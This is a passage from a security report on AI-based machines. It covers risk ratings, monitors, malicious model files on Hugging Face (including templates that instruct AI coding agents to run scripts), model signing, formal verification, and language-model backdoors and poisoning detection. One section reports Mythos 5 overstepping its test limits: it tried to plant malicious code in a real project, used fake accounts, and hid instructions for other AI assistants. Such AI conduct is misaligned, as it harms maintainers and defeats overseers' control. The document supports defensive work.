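Leaving out one factor can move a risk from 4 to 5, which might well make a manufacturer doubt the assessment. Breier and Hou give a more extreme example, an electromagnetic pulse that makes a chip skip the check on an update. Working out the attack for the first time may take up to six months, which brings the sum to 27. Following the published method takes about a week, and the sum is then 11 for someone attacking their own vehicle, 15 for someone in a workshop, and 21 for a stranger at a parked vehicle. The same attack on the same chip can therefore have any of the four feasibility ratings, and with a severe impact its risk ranges from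 2 to 5. This is a practical problem for the delivery vehicle, because such a pulse would defeat the signature check that had lowered the risk to 2.

Ratings also become outdated. Vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, and AI models that find software flaws by themselves now reduce the time and skill an attacker needs. Suppose a proficient attacker with such a model can break into the unsigned update server in a week, where an expert used to need a month. Without any change to the vehicle, the sum falls from 14 to 8 and the risk rises from 4 to 5.

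The best reply is to assume the product is vulnerable until evidence shows otherwise. Breier and Hou propose rating each hardware step for an attacker who already has instructions for it, and for whichever attacker has the widest access. A supplier's description of its countermeasures does not count as evidence that a chip resists an attack. The analysts reopen the rating when anyone publishes an attack on the same family of components. Under these rules, the pulse attack is rated 5 until an evaluation supports a lower value.

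This makes the ratings more cautious, but Breier and Hou have not measured whether two analysts would now agree. Their ten test cases were all successful attacks, so they can't show how often the rules would require expensive tests of a secure chip. Their reference values also exclude attacks on sensors, so the projector has no cautious default score. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to measure an attacker's effort against AI models in autonomous vehicles. They concluded that no single value could express it and used four, which people have to interpret one by one. Reference values for attacks on models would improve the existing method, and SHASAI's partners could derive some from tests on their three machines.

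Software can reduce the work of frequent reassessment. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes DefenseWeaver, which uses language models to build attack trees and score the five factors. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) links the steps of the standard to public catalogues of attacks so that analysts work from the same list. Both should help with outdated ratings but less with judgement, since a language model's score of 3 or 6 for expertise is also an estimate.

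### Why safety and security need one analysis

Safety engineers have their own procedure, hazard analysis, in which they work out what could fail and how badly it would hurt someone. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), security analysts derive the safety part of an impact rating from ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in cars. Apart from this link, the safety and security teams can work on separate documents, and each may undo the other's work.

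The safety and security teams have to assess the risk of an emergency stop together, because the safety team knows how dangerous the stop is and the security team knows how easily an outsider can cause it. A safety engineer wants the vehicle to stop when the link fails, when the camera sees nothing, or when the remote driver sends a stop message. An attacker can use each of these triggers. Blinding a camera takes little more than a strong lamp, and Kühr and colleagues give one such attack a risk of 4. The attack scores about 1 on the point scale, for the easy window of opportunity, so its feasibility is high and the risk depends only on the impact. If the vehicle rolls gently to the kerb and the parcel arrives late, the impact is moderate and the risk is 3. If it brakes hard in front of a lorry, the impact is severe and the risk is 5.

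Security measures can also prevent a necessary stop. A security team would normally have the vehicle reject every message without a valid signature. But if the vehicle's clock is wrong, it may mistake a genuine stop message for an old one and keep driving. One compromise is to accept unsigned stop messages but let them trigger only a gradual stop with the hazard lights on. An attacker could still delay deliveries, but both teams can probably accept that nuisance.

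*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a remotely driven vehicle's permitted area should depend on how well the vehicle can bring itself to a safe stop, using a system built only for that purpose. The proposal is meant to improve safety, but it would also keep the vehicle out of the places where an attacker with a jammer could do the most harm.

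A component with a safety certificate still needs a security analysis. Some car chips with the highest safety rating run the same program on two cores and compare the results. Breier and Hou cite experiments in which researchers successfully disturbed such chips. The comparison catches a random fault in one core, but an attacker may be able to disturb both cores in the same way.

### Four design patterns

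SHASAI's partners also promise design patterns for software and hardware. A good pattern records a problem, its solution and the solution's drawbacks. Designers can choose patterns based on which risks are still too high, such as the projector's.

Isolation separates the model from the code that controls the machine. The model runs on its own processor, or in a walled-off part of a shared one, and can send the control code only short messages in a fixed format, for example a list of up to 50 objects with their positions and scores. The control code discards anything else. An intruder who gets in through a flaw in an image library then can't send brake commands directly. Isolation requires extra hardware or a layer of separating software, and adds a small delay to every message. It fails if the intruder can reach the control code through shared memory or a shared driver. It also doesn't protect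 against messages that are correctly formed but false, such as an object list that leaves out a pedestrian.

A simple monitor that can overrule the model covers part of that gap. On the delivery vehicle it could compare the distance to the nearest obstacle with the distance the vehicle needs to stop:

v² / (2a) + v × t

Here v is the speed, a the braking rate and t the delay before the brakes act. At 5.6 m/s, with braking at 3.4 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the result is about 5.7 m. If anything in the vehicle's path is closer than that, the monitor brakes, whatever the model outputs. The program is short enough for engineers to prove that it follows this rule for every possible input. They can't prove that the detector is right for every input, partly because nobody has a formula for what a pedestrian looks like.

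Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, tested this pattern for Hitachi in a simulation described in *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026). A robot arm had to move a workpiece without hitting a worker who kept entering its space. An AI model that had learned by trial and error planned the movements, and the researchers added several protective checks. Across 10,000 simulated scenarios, each check raised the share that ended safely, and combining them raised it further. However, the arm finished its task less often, because the checks sometimes intervened when the model would have managed safely without them. The institute calls the lost productivity acceptable but gives no percentages. The scenarios didn't include an attacker, who could look for situations the checks don't cover or deliberately set off the monitor with a cardboard box.

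If a monitor relies on the same camera as the model, one projected image can fool both, so designers combine the monitor with redundant sensors of different kinds. A projector changes colours but not distances, so a laser scanner still measures the person in the road. A second camera would add less, because Kühr and colleagues list an attack that works on several cameras at once. If an attacker needs up to six months to find a way of deceiving both the camera and the laser scanner, the sum for the road scene rises from 15 to 28 and the risk falls to 2. However, this improvement comes entirely from elapsed time. Once somebody publishes a method, a proficient follower might need a week, which lowers the sum to 9 and raises the risk to 5. Kühr and colleagues already mention specially shaped objects that could confuse cameras and laser scanners together, so a rating of 2 would be optimistic.

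Extra sensors cost money, and the designer must decide what the vehicle does when they disagree. Suppose each of two sensors misses one person in 100 and raises a false alarm in one picture out of 1,000, independently of the other. A vehicle that brakes when either sensor reports a person misses only one person in 10,000 but brakes needlessly in about two pictures out of 1,000. If it brakes only when both agree, false alarms almost disappear, but an attacker needs to defeat only one sensor to stop it from braking.

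Least privilege means that every program and every person gets only the permissions that their task requires. ETSI requires this where an AI system interacts with other systems, and also tells developers to manage the risk of unused functions, such as a model's ability to process sound in a product that only needs pictures. On the vehicle, the update program could replace the weights only while the vehicle is parked, and the remote driver's account could steer but not install software. A thief with a driver's password could then misuse one vehicle but not plant a backdoor in the whole fleet. The main drawback is the work of listing the permissions and revising them for every new function, and developers in a hurry tend to grant too many.

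Least privilege can't prevent the misuse of a permission that the task needs. A remote driver has to be able to steer, so anyone who takes over the driver's account can too. The monitor would still brake in front of a person, whoever was steering. But eventually a harmless branch will block the road, and the operator will ask for a way to switch the monitor off. The designers should let very few people do this and limit the vehicle to walking pace while the monitor is off.

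## Vulnerable software, libraries and model files

A manufacturer can write a short, careful monitor for its delivery vehicle and still ship thousands of files written by others, and a flaw in any of them may let an intruder in. According to the CORDIS abstract, SHASAI's partners will build tools for "analyzing vulnerabilities in SW / HW dependencies" and for scanning software. The abstract doesn't list the programming languages, chips or model formats the tools will cover.

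### What an AI product inherits

The team behind a pedestrian detector writes only a small part of its code. The rest comes from a framework such as PyTorch for the calculations, a library for decoding images, and the libraries that these two depend on. ReversingLabs, a security company, cites an older count by its competitor Endor Labs, in which the top 100 open-source AI projects had an average of 208 direct and indirect dependencies. One project in five had more than 500. About half of the projects listed a dependency with a known vulnerability, though a project may never use the faulty part of a library.

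Drivers connect the operating system to the camera and the AI chip. Many run with the system's full rights, so a flaw in one can give an intruder control of the whole computer. Firmware, the built-in software of a modem or a chip, often comes as a binary without source code, and some is stored in read-only memory that nobody can change after manufacture. The product also inherits datasets and pretrained models. Errors or tampering in these end up in the weights, where a search for faulty code won't find them.

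### Model files that can run code

Python, the main language of AI development, has a standard format for saving objects called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include calling a function by name. This lets programmers save almost any object, but it also lets an attacker name a function that starts another program with the user's permissions while the file is loading. The usual PyTorch model files contain a pickle, so opening one from a stranger is about as risky as running a stranger's program.

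One remedy is a stricter loader. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch by default accepts only a limited set of functions from a model file. Users of older versions could turn on this restriction, but a crafted file could still bypass it in versions up to 2.5.1.

The other remedy is a format that holds only data. A safetensors file begins with a header that lists each block of weights with its name, number type, dimensions and position. The rest of the file is the weights, which the loader copies into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function. As with any file format, a programming error in the loader could still be dangerous.

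A model download can be unsafe even if its weights are safe, because it often includes a configuration file and Python code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case from 24 November 2026 on Hugging Face, a large public hub for sharing models. The security company JFrog found a fake Llama model whose configuration file directed the loading program to Python code that stole credentials. If the user had allowed code from the download, it ran before the program read any weights. An AI agent had built the model, and 14 seconds after the upload the agent infected its own machine and published its own keys. Five hours later the same account uploaded another model with no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no victims.

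### Malicious files on public hubs

Two days later, a researcher with the Malspark project scanned all the public models on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that five of them were malicious and had 2,428 downloads in total. All five used GGUF, a popular format for running language models on one's own computer. A GGUF file holds the model's weights and a chat template, a small script that formats each prompt before the model receives it.

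Two of the models, which had 1,946 of the downloads, had a Windows remote-control program attached after the last block of weights, where loaders don't read. The program was inert until 26 November, when the attacker updated the template so that the models began every reply with a command to unpack and run it. A reply is only text, so the attack still needed a user or an AI agent to execute the command. Whenever the user typed "What is", the other three models output instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script.

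According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), the account behind the two models uploaded them on 22 and 24 November, and Hugging Face had disabled all five malicious models by 28 November. A copy of one was still available on another site, Ollama. The number of infected computers is unknown and can't be inferred from downloads, because people who downloaded the two models before 26 November received the hidden program without its trigger, and one person may download a file several times.

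Faisal scanned 3,273,389 repositories, of which 226,310 held GGUF files. Five malicious repositories are about one in 45,000 of those with GGUF files, a low rate. But the scan was a snapshot, so it missed everything the hub had already removed, including JFrog's 13 repositories, and it could count only what its author knew how to recognise. Attackers attract downloads by imitating well-known names, so a user's risk depends more on how they choose a model than on the average rate. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes fake copies of the Qwen2 model that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. One of the most popular copies contained no neural network.

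The largest numbers come from "skills", packages of instructions and code that extend what an AI agent can do. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that attackers had cloned existing skills and only later added code to steal credentials. One family of these clones reached 1.7 million downloads. As with the chat template, someone who checked the first version would have found nothing wrong. A manufacturer should therefore record the fingerprint of the exact file it checked and treat every later version as a new file.

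SHASAI's three machines are unlikely to run uncensored chatbots or agent skills. But their developers may well download vision models from the same hubs and open them on computers that also hold the product's source code and signing keys.

### Bills of materials

When a new flaw becomes public, a manufacturer needs to find out quickly which of its products contain the faulty component. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of components with their names, versions and suppliers, usually in one of two standard formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. An AIBOM also lists models and datasets. This simplified entry describes a fictional delivery vehicle:

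```
Product:      street perception unit, release 2.3

Library:      picread
Version:      4.1.2
Supplier:     picread open-source project

Model:        kerbwatch-small
Revision:     7c1e
Source:       public model hub, account "kerbwatch"
Format:       PyTorch file (pickle)
Fingerprint:  9f3a...e21b
Signature:    none
Trained on:   StreetScenes 4 (stated by supplier)
Adapted with: own pictures, set 12
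```

A scanner compares the name and version of each library with a database of known vulnerabilities, most of which have a CVE number, a public identifier for one flaw. If the database lists a flaw in the code that picread uses to open TIFF pictures, in versions up to 4.1.4, the scanner will report version 4.1.2 as vulnerable. The entry doesn't show whether the vehicle ever opens a TIFF picture, and if the camera delivers only raw frames, an attacker probably can't reach the flaw. The report may also be a false alarm because some suppliers repair an old version without changing its number. Missing a real flaw is more dangerous, and this can happen if a programmer copied part of picread into the vehicle's own code, because the copy won't be on the list of libraries that the scanner checks.

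For the model, the scanner can warn that the file is a pickle and has no signature, and it can check that the file still matches its recorded fingerprint. It can't confirm the training data, because the training-data line only repeats the supplier's statement, and it can't rule out a backdoor in the weights. ARMO, a security vendor, argues that conventional scanners treat every component as a package with a version and a list of published flaws. Few models have such a list, so a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is safe.

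Some tools therefore open the model file itself. lab700xdev's *AIsbom* presents a scanner that checks pickle, safetensors and GGUF files for signs of malware and for licence problems. The lists can also be produced on a large scale. Securin's *Bringing in the BoM Squad, Part 2* reports AIBOMs for about 500,000 models on Hugging Face, which together used more than 3,000 libraries. ICCS's *CoEvolution* describes another EU project, which plans to attach a bill of materials to each AI model and use it to assess the model's risks. SHASAI's partners could save work by adopting an existing format.

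A complete list soon produces more warnings than a small company can handle. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) quotes a count by the security firm VulnCheck of 100,000 vulnerabilities published in 2026 by mid-November, of which 1,363 (about 1.4 per cent) were known to have been exploited. It makes sense to fix those first, along with flaws that a stranger can reach over the network. The rest still carry risk, because attackers may be using some of them unnoticed and general statistics probably include few attacks on meat-cutting machines.

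### What a signature on a model proves

The missing signature in the fictional entry matters because an intruder on a model hub could replace both a file and its fingerprint, as could an intruder on the vehicle's update server. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model under test hacked Hugging Face, a model hub, in July 2026.

To sign a model, its developer computes a fingerprint of every file in the folder, lists the fingerprints, and signs the list with a secret key. The user checks the signature with the matching public key, then recomputes the fingerprints and compares them with the list. The list has to include the configuration, the code and the chat template, since attackers have used all three. Keeping the secret key safe for years is difficult, so the free service Sigstore replaces it with a certificate that expires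 after ten minutes. The developer logs in with an existing account and signs, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log.

A valid signature proves who published the files and that nobody has changed them since. The account behind the two GGUF models could have signed them, so the user also needs a list of trusted publishers. The method fails if an attacker takes over a trusted publisher's account, though the public log gives the real owner a chance to notice a signature they didn't make.

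### Finding flaws that nobody has reported

Bills of materials help only with known flaws. To find unknown ones, developers use static analysis, which examines code without running it, and fuzzing, which runs a program on many altered inputs.

Suppose picread calculates how much memory a colour picture needs by multiplying width, height and 3, and stores the result as a 32-bit number. The largest such number is 4,294,967,295. For a picture that declares itself 40,000 pixels wide and high, the calculation goes wrong:

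40,000 × 40,000 × 3 = 4,800,000,000, which the program stores as 4,800,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = 505,032,704

The program reserves about 505 million bytes and then tries to write 4.8 billion, overwriting other data in memory. An attacker who controls the picture may be able to use this to run code.

A static analyser can trace the width and height from the file to the multiplication and report that nothing limits them. It may raise the same alarm when an earlier check does limit them but is too complicated for it to analyse. Developers who see many false alarms tend to stop reading the reports. A fuzzer changes bytes in sample pictures, keeps the pictures that reach new parts of the code, changes those again, and watches for a crash. A crash is strong evidence of a bug, but the fuzzer has to produce a large enough width and height to trigger it. A run without crashes doesn't show that the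 code handles untested pictures safely.

Both methods have trouble with logic bugs, in which a program breaks its own rules without crashing. For example, an update program might accept an old, correctly signed version with a known security hole. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, tested four ways of finding such bugs with language models, and the simplest methods worked best.

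AI has also made formal verification, a much stronger method, practical. It requires a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property for every permitted input, and a small program checks each step of the proof. Writing such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs for 123 open-source libraries, written by its model Claude in a project with the company Theorem. The project started from existing fuzzing tests, which a fuzzer runs on millions of inputs. Claude proved that the test programs don't crash on any input up to 64 MB.

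OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Nobody will read these proofs or needs to, because the checker verifies them. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

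According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers 239 test programs in a modelled version of Linux on RISC-V, a type of processor. It does not extend to products that call other functions of the 123 libraries. It also does not extend to products with a different type of processor, because the proofs concern the compiled code. Work on other processors has begun. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the processor type in most PCs and servers, which is harder to model than RISC-V.

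*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a more lasting limit, which is that a proof covers only the property someone wrote down and the model of the program they used. As proofs become easier to produce, most of the difficulty moves to stating the right property. For example, "brakes for every pedestrian" is harder to state than "does not crash".

Even an unfinished proof helps find bugs, because whoever writes it has to consider every odd case. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents translate the program that runs most Python code into a language for writing proofs. With 16 per cent of the program translated, they had 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

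Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* suggests that proofs could eventually replace the race to repair flaws. That is still some way off for a product with 200 dependencies, closed drivers and firmware. A manufacturer could sensibly start with the few libraries that read outside data, such as the image decoder and the radio software. SHASAI's partners planned their scanning tools before these results appeared, and they would do well to include such proofs.

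### An AI model that tried to plant a flaw

The same abilities can serve an attacker, and in one case an AI model attacked a software project without anyone asking it to. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Mythos 5 could break into a simulated company network and retrieve a piece of data. After its first attempts failed, Mythos 5 found that a server in the network sometimes contacted GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*, reports that the model then tried to get malicious code into a real project there so that the server would download it.

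The project's maintainer rejected the code. Mythos 5 submitted a rewritten version, used fake accounts to press for its approval, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. It kept trying until it reached the limit on how much text it could process. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI reports no real-world harm.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 had internet access during the test, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic uses in its generally released models were off. The model took actions beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, but these conditions were unusual, so the figure can't be applied to everyday use. The follow-up experiments are more worrying. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation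 in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The incident gives manufacturers less reason to assume that an open-source project's many reviewers will catch bad code. A model can easily produce plausible contributions and invent supporters for them, while many libraries depend on one or two volunteers. Manufacturers can protect themselves a little by waiting several days before they adopt a new version. Hugging Face disabled the malicious models from November within a week of their upload, so a manufacturer that waited this long would have avoided them. But waiting doesn't always help. The cloned skills, for example, were clean at first.

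### Patching fast and patching safely

Waiting to install a new version is also risky, since the update may fix a flaw that attackers already know. Google has reported that attackers use AI to work backwards from a security patch to the flaw it fixes, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Publishing a patch can therefore increase the danger to machines that haven't installed it.

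The number of patches is growing too. The Straits Times reported that Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security said that emergency patches now reach core systems within hours, "often without the full testing cycle", and that this speed causes failures.

A series of outages that month seemed to support this. Hurried patching is a plausible cause of some of them, but few have been shown to result from it. The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that a network at the National Security Agency had failed because some systems did not restart after urgent patches to PHP, a language behind many websites. AI had helped to find the flaws in PHP. The agency mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance". Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network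 fix, but Grantham-Philips and colleagues note that the company didn't say what the fix was for and that it ruled out AI as the cause.

Machines like SHASAI's three are harder to patch than an office computer. A food producer has to stop the line to update a cutter, and may have to repeat the safety tests before anyone works near the blade again. The delivery vehicle can install an update only while it is parked. If an update to the eye tracker fails on a Friday evening, its user may be unable to speak until Monday. All three may also stay in use after the supplier of a library or chip has stopped issuing patches, even though the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to address vulnerabilities during a product's support period.

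Until a patch is ready and tested, the manufacturer can often make the flaw harder to reach. If picread has a flaw in its TIFF code, a one-line setting that rejects TIFF pictures is much easier to test than a new version of the library. A factory can disconnect the cutter from the internet and let it exchange data with only one other computer. These measures are also the only remedy for flaws in read-only firmware, short of replacing the part.

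The manufacturer should release the patch to a few machines first. With a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, it might update 20 and wait a day. A faulty patch then disables 20 vehicles instead of 1,000, but the other 980 stay exposed for one more day. That delay is worth accepting if exploiting the flaw requires opening the case, but not if attackers are already exploiting it over the mobile network.

Each machine can also keep the previous version in a second area of memory and return to it if the new one fails to start. This would especially suit the eye tracker, whose user could go on speaking after a bad update. The manufacturer has to disable the old version once the new one has run reliably for a while, or an attacker could crash the new version to bring the old flaw back.

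## Poisoned training data and backdoors in pretrained models

A fault in a model's weights has no CVE number and no line of code that a manufacturer can patch, as it could in a faulty library. According to CORDIS, SHASAI's partners have promised tools for "detecting poisoned data and backdoors in pretrained models", without naming a method. Researchers have published several methods, and how well each works depends heavily on the attack.

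### A backdoor in the cutting machine

The crudest kind of data poisoning makes a model worse at everything. If someone shifted every outline in a meat-cutting machine's training pictures by a centimetre, it would cut badly from the first day and its maker would notice. A backdoor is harder to notice because it stays inactive until its trigger appears in the input.

Suppose the manufacturer buys 10,000 labelled pictures of pork loins from a contractor. An attacker at the contractor pastes a small blue tag into 100 of them and, only in those pictures, moves the outline to include a steel clamp. Training adjusts the weights to fit all the examples, and the easiest way to fit these 100 is to move the outline whenever a blue tag is visible. The machine then cuts correctly until somebody leaves a blue tag on the table and the blade hits the clamp.

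Write w for the weights the model would have had, w′ for the backdoored ones, x ⊕ t for a picture x with the trigger t added, and y* for the attacker's chosen output. A backdoor has to meet two conditions:

1. Pr[f(x, w′) = y] ≈ Pr[f(x, w) = y], for ordinary pictures x with the right answer y
2. Pr[f(x ⊕ t, w′) = y*] ≈ 1

For outlines, "=" means "within a small tolerance". Because of the first condition, an ordinary accuracy test on 2,000 pictures without a blue tag will not reveal the backdoor. The probability in the second condition is the attack success rate.

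The attacker poisoned 100 of the 10,000 examples in the cutter's data, or 1 per cent, and changed their labels. Researchers call this a dirty-label attack, and a person looking through the outlines might spot it. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only the pictures and leaves the labels correct, so checking the labels doesn't help.

Backdoors are easy to confuse with ordinary errors. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass. Nobody planted this shortcut, but an attacker who discovers it can use it like a trigger. An evasion attack also relies on a special input, but the attacker has to search for a weak spot in a model that nobody has tampered with. A tester often can't tell from the outputs alone which of these is the cause. The safetensors format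 keeps malicious code out of model files, but a backdoor consists of ordinary weights, so a safetensors file can carry one just as a pickle file can.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with hiding the first such Trojan in a neural network in 2013. Gu and colleagues made the attack widely known in 2017 with BadNets, in which a traffic-sign model did well on test data but misread a stop sign with a simple visual mark on it. The backdoor could remain after somebody trained the model further for a new task, as most manufacturers do with a pretrained model.

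### How little poison is enough

An insider could tamper with 1 per cent of a contractor's pictures. For a language model trained on hundreds of billions of words from the web, 1 per cent would be billions of words, an unrealistic amount to tamper with, so for years researchers assumed that larger models were safer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption.

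The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Larger models got proportionally more text, as is usual. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. They wanted the models to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

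The attack did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score for how improbable a text is. An increase of 50 already meant noticeable gibberish, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

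Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the later stage in which developers train a model to refuse harmful requests. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, whether these were mixed with 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. If this holds generally, collecting more data doesn't weaken the attack, and it gives an attacker more places to insert poisoned examples.

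The study has important limits. Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy, and a backdoor that makes an agent leak passwords might need many more examples. The largest model was small by current standards. In a separate experiment on an existing model, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers also didn't test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the safety training that normally follows. Earlier evidence is mixed, though Reese and colleagues cite an experiment in which three of four kinds of backdoor survived when 0.1 per cent of the original training data was poisoned.

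Fine-tuning a model, meaning training it further on the user's own data, can itself trigger a backdoor, according to *You Are the Trigger* (2026). A manufacturer could test a downloaded model, find it harmless, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model for its product.

Souly and colleagues tested only text, so their results don't show how many poisoned examples it would take to compromise the meat cutter's model. But they do suggest that a manufacturer should ask how many training examples an outsider could have tampered with, and not be much reassured if those are a small percentage of the data.

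### Reconstructing the trigger

One way to find a backdoor is to work backwards from the model. For each possible output c, the detector searches for the smallest change t that turns most pictures into c:

choose t to minimise L(f(x₁ ⊕ t, w), c) + … + L(f(xₙ ⊕ t, w), c) + λ × size(t)

The number λ sets how heavily the search penalizes large changes. In a clean traffic-sign model, getting every sign classified as "stop" might take a patch of several hundred pixels. If a dozen pixels are enough for one class, somebody has probably trained that shortcut into the model. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) describes a leading detector, K-Arm, that flags a model when the trigger it finds is smaller than a threshold. Other detectors look for a class that stands out from the rest, so an attacker might defeat them by planting a backdoor in every class.

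The search is slow when there are many possible outputs. For models that locate objects in a picture, older detectors needed about 50 hours per model, while a detector built for such models needed a few hundred seconds. Large or diffuse triggers, such as a colour filter over the whole picture, are harder to reconstruct than a sticker. The formula is also poorly suited to the cutter's outline, because there is no short list of outputs c to try. Detectors for eye trackers have the same problem.

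Language models have too many possible triggers to search directly, so a team in TrojAI, the US research programme that Reese and colleagues describe, searched for the hidden response instead. Its detector, BAIT, tries each word as the start of the response and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probabilities to the words that follow. This works if the attacker trained the model to produce a fixed sentence, but it should work less well if the backdoor's output varies, as it would with faulty code.

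Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner that tries to extract poisoned training data from the model itself. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner gets the model to reproduce examples it memorised in training, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks those strings by their effect on the model's output and internal attention. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. In tests on six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them.

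The scanner's first step can fail if the trigger is a topic or a tone. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this step on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about a Harry Potter title and would not have triggered it. The test covered one step on one model, and the researchers who ran it have a rival method. Still, a topic is an obvious choice of trigger for an attacker who knows how the scanner works.

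A detector may be able to find a backdoor without the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the trigger also activated the backdoors studied. But Souly and colleagues found that phrases similar to their trigger mostly failed to activate the backdoor. How closely a phrase must match the trigger probably depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor, so a defender shouldn't rely on similar phrases to reveal it.

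### Statistics on data and activations

A manufacturer who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. A method called spectral signatures trains a model on the suspect data, then passes each picture through the model and records the activations, the intermediate numbers in one of the last layers. Among pictures with the same label, the trigger affects the activations of only the poisoned ones, so these tend to lie far out along the direction in which the activations vary most. The method discards the pictures that lie furthest out.

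*RPP* (2026) compares several such methods against ten attacks. The table gives some of the results as the share of poisoned examples caught and the share of clean ones wrongly flagged. Narcissus is a clean-label attack.

| Method | BadNets: caught | BadNets: false alarms | Narcissus: caught | Narcissus: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 93.1% | 5.6% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Activation clustering | 97.8% | 2.8% | 9.3% | 26.7% |
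| ASSET | 89.9% | 17.8% | 92.1% | 4.3% |

At the rates for BadNets, spectral signatures would remove 93 of the cutter's 100 poisoned pictures, along with about 554 of the 9,900 clean ones. The manufacturer can easily do without those clean pictures. Against Narcissus, the same method would miss 88 of the 100 poisoned pictures. ASSET does well in both columns but caught only 52.9 per cent of the poisoned samples in another attack, Sleeper Agent, so one test is not enough to choose a method.

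Activations can also reveal a trigger while the model is running. In TrojAI's tests on language models, a simple classifier using the activations usually detected when a backdoor was active. It did worse when the attacker had trained the model to respond at a random point after the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated prompts with a trigger from others almost perfectly when the trigger made a model switch from English to French or German. But the internal features that detected the trigger didn't always control the response, so blocking them may not stop the backdoor.

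### Learning from known backdoors

Someone with many models already labelled clean or backdoored can train a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's inputs are summary statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the spread of the weights and the singular values of the weight matrices. Detection is fast because it doesn't require running the model being examined.

TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, built such collections on a large scale. The standards institute NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, and ran the competing teams' detectors on models the teams had never seen. The programme's main score became AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Reese and colleagues report results for both approaches in five of the rounds:

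| Task of the models | Trigger reconstruction and related methods | Classifier on weights |
|---|---|---|
| Locating objects in pictures | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Navigating a simple game world | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| The same, with random layouts | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Recognising malicious Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Recognising malicious network traffic | 0.71 | 0.72 |

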